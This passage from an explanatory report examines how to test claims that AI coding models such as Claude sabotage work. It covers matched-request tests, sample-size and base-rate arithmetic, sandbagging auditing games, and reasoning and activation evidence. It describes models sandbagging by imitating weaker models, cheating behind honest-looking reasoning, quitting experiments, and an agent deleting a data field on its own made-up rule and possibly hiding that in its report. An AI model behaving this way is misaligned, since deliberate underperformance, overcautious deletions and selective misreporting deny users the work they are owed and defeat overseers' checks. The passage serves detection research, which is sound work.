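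Two earlier disputes suggest some caution about both users' suspicions and Anthropic's statements. In 2025, when users complained that Claude's code had got worse, some suspected Anthropic of throttling Claude deliberately. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* reports that Anthropic found two bugs affecting Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5, and said that it never degrades quality on purpose. In April 2026 Anthropic blamed engineering missteps for a month-long decline in Claude Code, its programming tool. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The users were right that the code had got worse, though those who suspected throttling seem to have been wrong about the cause.

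Anthropic had also disclosed that it limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, so weak code from that model in those areas could be the best it can do. A model may also give up. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, reports from Anthropic's system card that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A model that quits openly isn't hiding anything, though a user who expected a result might well call it sabotage.

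### What an apology is worth

Some users asked Claude whether it had sabotaged them. One got it to write that the Keeper case "was sabotage of that user, full stop," though Claude said in the same answer that it could not confirm or rule out a motive.

In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) argues that such answers prove nothing, because a model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even after making a good choice. He suggests testing this by pretending to be angry about work that went well, and says the model will give in. He traces this to training that rewards models for following instructions. Asking can still be useful, because the answer sometimes points to a forgotten remark much earlier in the session that explains the change, and the user can then look it up.

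His point has a simple mathematical form. Evidence counts toward sabotage only if it is more common after sabotage than after an honest mistake. The ratio of the two rates is the *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | sabotage) / P(evidence | honest mistake)

If a model confesses under pressure in 95% of cases when it sabotaged the code and in 90% when it did not, a confession multiplies the odds of sabotage by about 1.06. A chance of 1 in 1,000 before the confession becomes about 1 in 950 afterwards. A tester can measure the rate of false confessions by accusing the model of sabotaging code that is known to be fine.

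Breunig thinks many of the complaints arise because developers now build models to be proactive. These models make many decisions without asking, because users dislike constant questions, and they produce more work than anyone can review. When he used Claude for unusual machine-learning experiments, an offhand remark could lead it to change several variables in the next run without telling him. Written instructions to change one thing at a time largely fixed this. He saw similar behaviour in GPT and GLM models, and in models with their guardrails removed, so Anthropic's safety training is unlikely to be the only cause. However, he gives no counts, and his experience can't establish what happened in other people's projects.

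Breunig also noted on 27 November that he had not yet seen the accusers release full session records or repeatable experiments.

### Matched requests

In one such experiment, a *matched-request test*, the tester gives a model the same task many times in two versions that differ only in the suspected trigger, as in the earlier comparison of code for training data with code for customer records. Each run should start in a fresh session, since a rule that Claude made for itself in one run could carry over to the next. The two versions should also alternate, so that a bug in the service affects both equally.

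#### Samples and thresholds

The tester has to decide what counts as a serious slowdown before looking at the results, for example a correct program that takes more than ten times as long as the reference on a large input. Suppose 10% of programs are that slow normally and 20% are with the trigger. The formula used earlier for concealed limits gives the number of programs needed in each group:

n = 7.84 × [0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8] / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

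The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². A difference has to reach 1.96 standard errors to pass the usual 5% test, and the extra 0.84 gives a real difference of the assumed size an 80% chance of passing. Smaller effects need far more samples:

| Serious slowdowns without the trigger | With the trigger | Programs in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 59 |
| 10% | 20% | 196 |
| 10% | 15% | 682 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,834 |

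Ten programs for each of 20 tasks are better than 200 for one task, because the trigger may affect only some kinds of work. A tester who tries many triggers also needs a stricter significance threshold. With 20 harmless triggers and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have an effect. Dividing the threshold by 20 lowers that chance to about 5%, but raises the number of programs needed in each group from 196 to about 370.

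#### Blind scoring and a control model

Whoever scores the code should not know which version of the request produced it. This knowledge can't bias a timer, but when a person or a model judges the code, the tester should remove comments and rename variables that give away the purpose, shuffle the two groups together, and reveal which is which only after the scoring.

A *control model* is one that the tester has no reason to suspect. If both the control and the suspect model write slower code for training data, the wording of the request probably makes the task harder. If only the suspect does, the trigger affects something particular to that model. Showing that the suspect's rate of slow code rises more than the control's takes more samples than showing that it rises at all. If the control's rate stays at 10% and the suspect's goes from 10% to 20%, the tester needs about 340 programs in each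 of the four groups (each model with and without the trigger).

#### The first test of the November claims

Xinya Du published a preliminary test of this kind within days. *Claude-Sabotage* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes 295 sessions in which Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, received the same tasks under three conditions. In the first, the tasks had no introduction. In the second, Claude Code was told that its code would become training material for a new language model. In the third, it was also told that no human would check the result.

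In one task, Claude had to write code for graphics processors that compiled, gave correct results and ran faster than the standard version. In the other, it had to find a fault planted in the training code for a small language model. Claude took more steps when the introduction changed, but the test did not show that its results got worse.

This is better evidence than any of the viral posts, because only the introduction changed. Users pay for the extra steps, but those steps could equally come from extra care. Du did not establish a drop in quality, but that is weak evidence that there was none. If Du divided the sessions evenly, there were about 49 for each introduction on each task. A test of that size can reliably detect a rise in failures from 10% to about 32%, but would often miss a smaller one. Measuring how much faster the graphics code ran, instead of only whether it was faster,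 might have revealed smaller differences.

Adding any introduction could also change how a model works. A fourth group with an equally long introduction about something harmless, such as training material for a programming course, would help separate the effect of AI development from the effect of extra text.

#### Replaying the Keeper case

Keeper could run a matched test from its own logs by restarting Claude many times from just before the first helper agent made its rule, with the field named "skin tone" in half of the runs and "hair length" in the other half. If Claude deleted skin tone far more often, the field's subject would be the cause. That result would fit both Anthropic's account and Kozloski's, since an overcautious model and one that imposes an ideology would both single out skin tone.

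Keeper should therefore also count how often Claude's final report mentions the deletion. If Claude reports it equally often for both fields, overcaution is a good explanation. If Claude usually reports deleting hair length but not skin tone, it is hiding the change selectively, which is much closer to sabotage.

### Why most flags are wrong

A matched test shows whether a trigger affects a model's code on average, but a company usually wants to know whether one particular code change is sabotage. It will probably rely on an automatic check to flag suspicious changes. If sabotage is rare, most of the changes that even a good check flags will not be sabotage.

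Suppose a check catches 90% of sabotaged changes and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, and 1 change in 1,000 is sabotaged. In 100,000 changes:

| | Number of changes | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged | 100 | 90 |
| Honest | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,085 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flags are correct, or about 1.8%. A flag is 18 times as likely on sabotaged code as on other code (0.90/0.05), which is a respectable likelihood ratio. But the odds of sabotage were 1 to 999 before the flag, so the flag raises them to only 18 to 999.

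The check would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1 honest change in 1,000 for half of its flags to be right. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, the share of correct flags would rise to about 24% among changes that both flag. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because an honest program with an unusual nested loop might well look suspicious to both checks.

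The same check is much more useful where sabotage is common. If 1 change in 10 were sabotaged, two-thirds of the flags would be right. A company whose matched test has shown a large effect can therefore take a flag more seriously than one that has only heard a rumour.

Viral accusations have the same problem. If a million projects use a model that badly damages 1 project in 10,000 by accident, even an honest model will produce about 100 alarming stories. The people who post them are also the ones with the most alarming logs.

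### Auditing games

Nobody outside Anthropic knew the truth about the November cases, so nobody could use them to find out which kinds of evidence are reliable. In an *auditing game*, a red team trains some models to misbehave, and a blue team has to find out which ones. The researchers know the answer because they trained the models.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published by Taylor and colleagues in December 2025, describes a game in which a red team fine-tuned five models. Some underperformed under certain conditions, including one that had learned to write worse code that still looked plausible, and others were benign. The blue team could not reliably tell the underperforming models from the benign ones.

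Methods that used only the models' answers failed because the red team had taught its models to imitate a weaker one. A model that sandbags crudely can be caught because it fails easy questions while solving hard ones, but a model that makes the same mistakes as a weaker model leaves no such pattern. The same problem arises with code. In Anthropic's 2025 study, the deliberately poor work of Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked much like the honest work of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a reviewer who sees a mediocre program cannot tell from the program alone whether its author could do better.

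Examining the models' activations was more promising but didn't work on every kind of model the red team built. Training on a correct answer, described earlier, was the most successful approach, although it also improved some benign models. Taylor and colleagues recommend it mainly for removing sandbagging, which can be done without first deciding whether a model is sandbagging.

In 2026, Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit on an easier case, an overt saboteur, and reported that the audit could catch it. This is a useful minimum standard, but it provides little evidence about whether the audit would catch a model that degrades code rarely and in ways that look like ordinary mistakes. The sandbagging game is a closer comparison for slow code, and the auditors did badly in it.

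### Evidence of intent

#### Stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Probably the strongest evidence of intent an investigator can get is a written plan to slow down a function, followed by a function with exactly that fault and a report that doesn't mention it. The plan is much better evidence than a later confession because the model wrote it before anyone accused it. The Keeper logs are valuable because they record what Claude's agents wrote while they worked.

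A stated plan to insert a bug is not enough to show sabotage unless the code contains that bug. In Chaudhary's experiment, GPT-4o-mini sometimes planned a bug and then submitted a correct program. Innocent-looking reasoning is even weaker evidence. Golechha and colleagues trained a model with a penalty for drifting from its starting point, and it cheated while its reasoning described an honest attempt. Some products also hide the reasoning or show only a summary, so a user may have nothing to examine.

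#### Internal activations

Activations might reveal an aim that the model doesn't write down. Anthropic already uses them to look for awareness of being tested. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the readings connected the awareness to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

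cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in size or even in direction. The same objection would apply to a reading that seemed to show an intention to sabotage. The pattern might accompany the fault without causing it. Yan and Yao found this with insecure code, where the parts of the model that best revealed a vulnerability were mostly not the parts that produced it.

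A researcher can test whether an activation pattern contributes to the fault by changing it and running the task again. If suppressing a pattern associated with deception makes the slow loop disappear in most runs, while suppressing a random pattern of the same size does not, the first pattern helps cause the fault. The researcher also has to know how often the pattern appears when the same model writes slow code unintentionally, because a reading with a 5% false positive rate has the same weakness as any other flag. Only someone with access to the model's weights can do any of this, so Keeper, Astropulse and Claude's other customers cannot.

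#### Recovered ability

If a model writes a slow program and then a fast one when someone asks again, it was able to write the fast one, but the slow one could still have been either sabotage or carelessness. The fix is about as likely in both cases, because an honest model that used a list where it needed a set will usually correct the mistake once someone points it out, and so would a saboteur trying to appear helpful.

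Recovery is more informative when it is limited to certain kinds of request. Suppose the model writes the fast version in 95% of ordinary requests but in only 60% of requests that mention its replacement, and a small amount of training on correct answers brings the second figure back to 95%. The model then already had the ability and was using it less when the request mentioned replacement. It could have been pursuing an aim of its own, or it could have learned a bad habit from its training data, which might also explain the CrowdStrike result for DeepSeek. The model's stated reasoning or a successful experiment on its activations could help to decide between these explanations.

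If the extra training raises performance on both kinds of request equally, the model may just have learned to do the task better.
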